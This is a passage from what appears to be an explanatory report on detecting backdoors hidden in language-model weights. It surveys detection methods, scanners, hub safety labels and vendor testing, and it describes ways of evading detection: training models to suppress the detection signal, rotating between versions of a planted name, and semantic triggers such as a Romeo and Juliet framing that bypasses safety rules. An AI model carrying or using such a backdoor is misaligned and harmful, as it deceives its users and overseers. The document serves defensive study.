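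Khilar's method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect model's and looks for a word to which the altered weights respond unusually strongly, without running the suspect model. For the capital-cities model, it returned "ledger". But when Khilar trained models specifically to keep this signal low, the method failed on every one, and their backdoors worked as well as before. The successful tests used models with only about 360 million weights. Khilar quotes TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, as concluding that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

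Tanveer's scanner labelled the fifth backdoored model "suspicious", but it gave every clean model the same label. The label is therefore useless for deciding what to download, though the scanner's other output can help a specialist investigate.

Sun and colleagues look for poisoning without a trigger phrase. Their method compares a suspect model with the original on 141 kinds of task, picks the three where their predictions differ most, and searches for text that keeps appearing in the suspect model's answers but never in the original's. Many of its misses were models in which the poisoning had barely worked. Given the right task, it detected 46 of the 49 successful attacks on one family of models. It can't find a poisoned task that isn't on its list, and one attack evaded detection by rotating between five versions of the planted name.

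Triggers that depend on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered them in toy models but not in more realistic ones, even though they already knew the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports partial success with a backdoor that bypasses a model's safety rules when two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character, which didn't activate the backdoor but would give an investigator a starting point.

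Detection methods can report high scores after little testing. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false positives and calls its system "production-ready", but the evaluation used only one backdoored model. The paper leaves tests on other models and other kinds of backdoor to future work.

### Who tests behaviour?

A "Safe" label on Hugging Face doesn't indicate whether a model's weights contain a backdoor. The labels come from tools that examine files and code, and Hugging Face's documented checks don't include prompting a model and judging its answers. VirusTotal lists hidden backdoors among the threats to AI models, but the tools it describes also examine files and code. ModelShield does run each model, but it monitors what happens on the computer and doesn't assess the quality of the output.

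Microsoft offers malware scanning for high-visibility models in Foundry, its model catalogue. When it announced the backdoor scanner, the company didn't promise to run it on that catalogue.

Some security companies, including Protect AI and Cisco, sell behavioural testing. Their products send a model large numbers of hostile prompts and grade the answers. This is a reasonable way to measure how easily users can get dangerous advice from a model, but it would find a backdoor only if one of the prompts happened to contain something close to the trigger.

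There is little public evidence from independent tests. Sun and colleagues tested a research tool, and their result doesn't apply to commercial products that work differently. A company considering such a product could ask the vendor to try it on a set of models without saying which few have planted backdoors.

### Backdoored models on public hubs

Hugging Face hosts models with backdoors in their weights, but the clearest examples come from researchers. Two of the models in Microsoft's test were public copies of the *Sleeper Agents* experiment and had "backdoor" in their names. The criminal attacks described in earlier sections all relied on program code, a script or a chat template.

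This is only weak evidence that criminals haven't planted backdoors. MalHug and ModelShield searched hundreds of thousands of models for malicious code, but the detector studies above tested at most a few hundred models each, mostly ones the researchers had made, so they can't show how common backdoors are on a hub.

A hub-wide search for such a rare threat would probably raise mostly false alarms, as scans for malicious files do. These alarms might be quicker to check than a pickle scanner's warnings, because Microsoft's scanner also returns a suspected trigger that an investigator can try.

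Criminals also have easier options than a backdoor in the weights. Malicious code can steal passwords as soon as a model loads, while a backdoor helps them only if the victim uses the model for something valuable and the trigger reaches the model. Both conditions are more likely to be met when the model runs an AI agent with access to credentials. The trigger in *SilentCall*, for instance, would reach any agent whose instructions include the current date.
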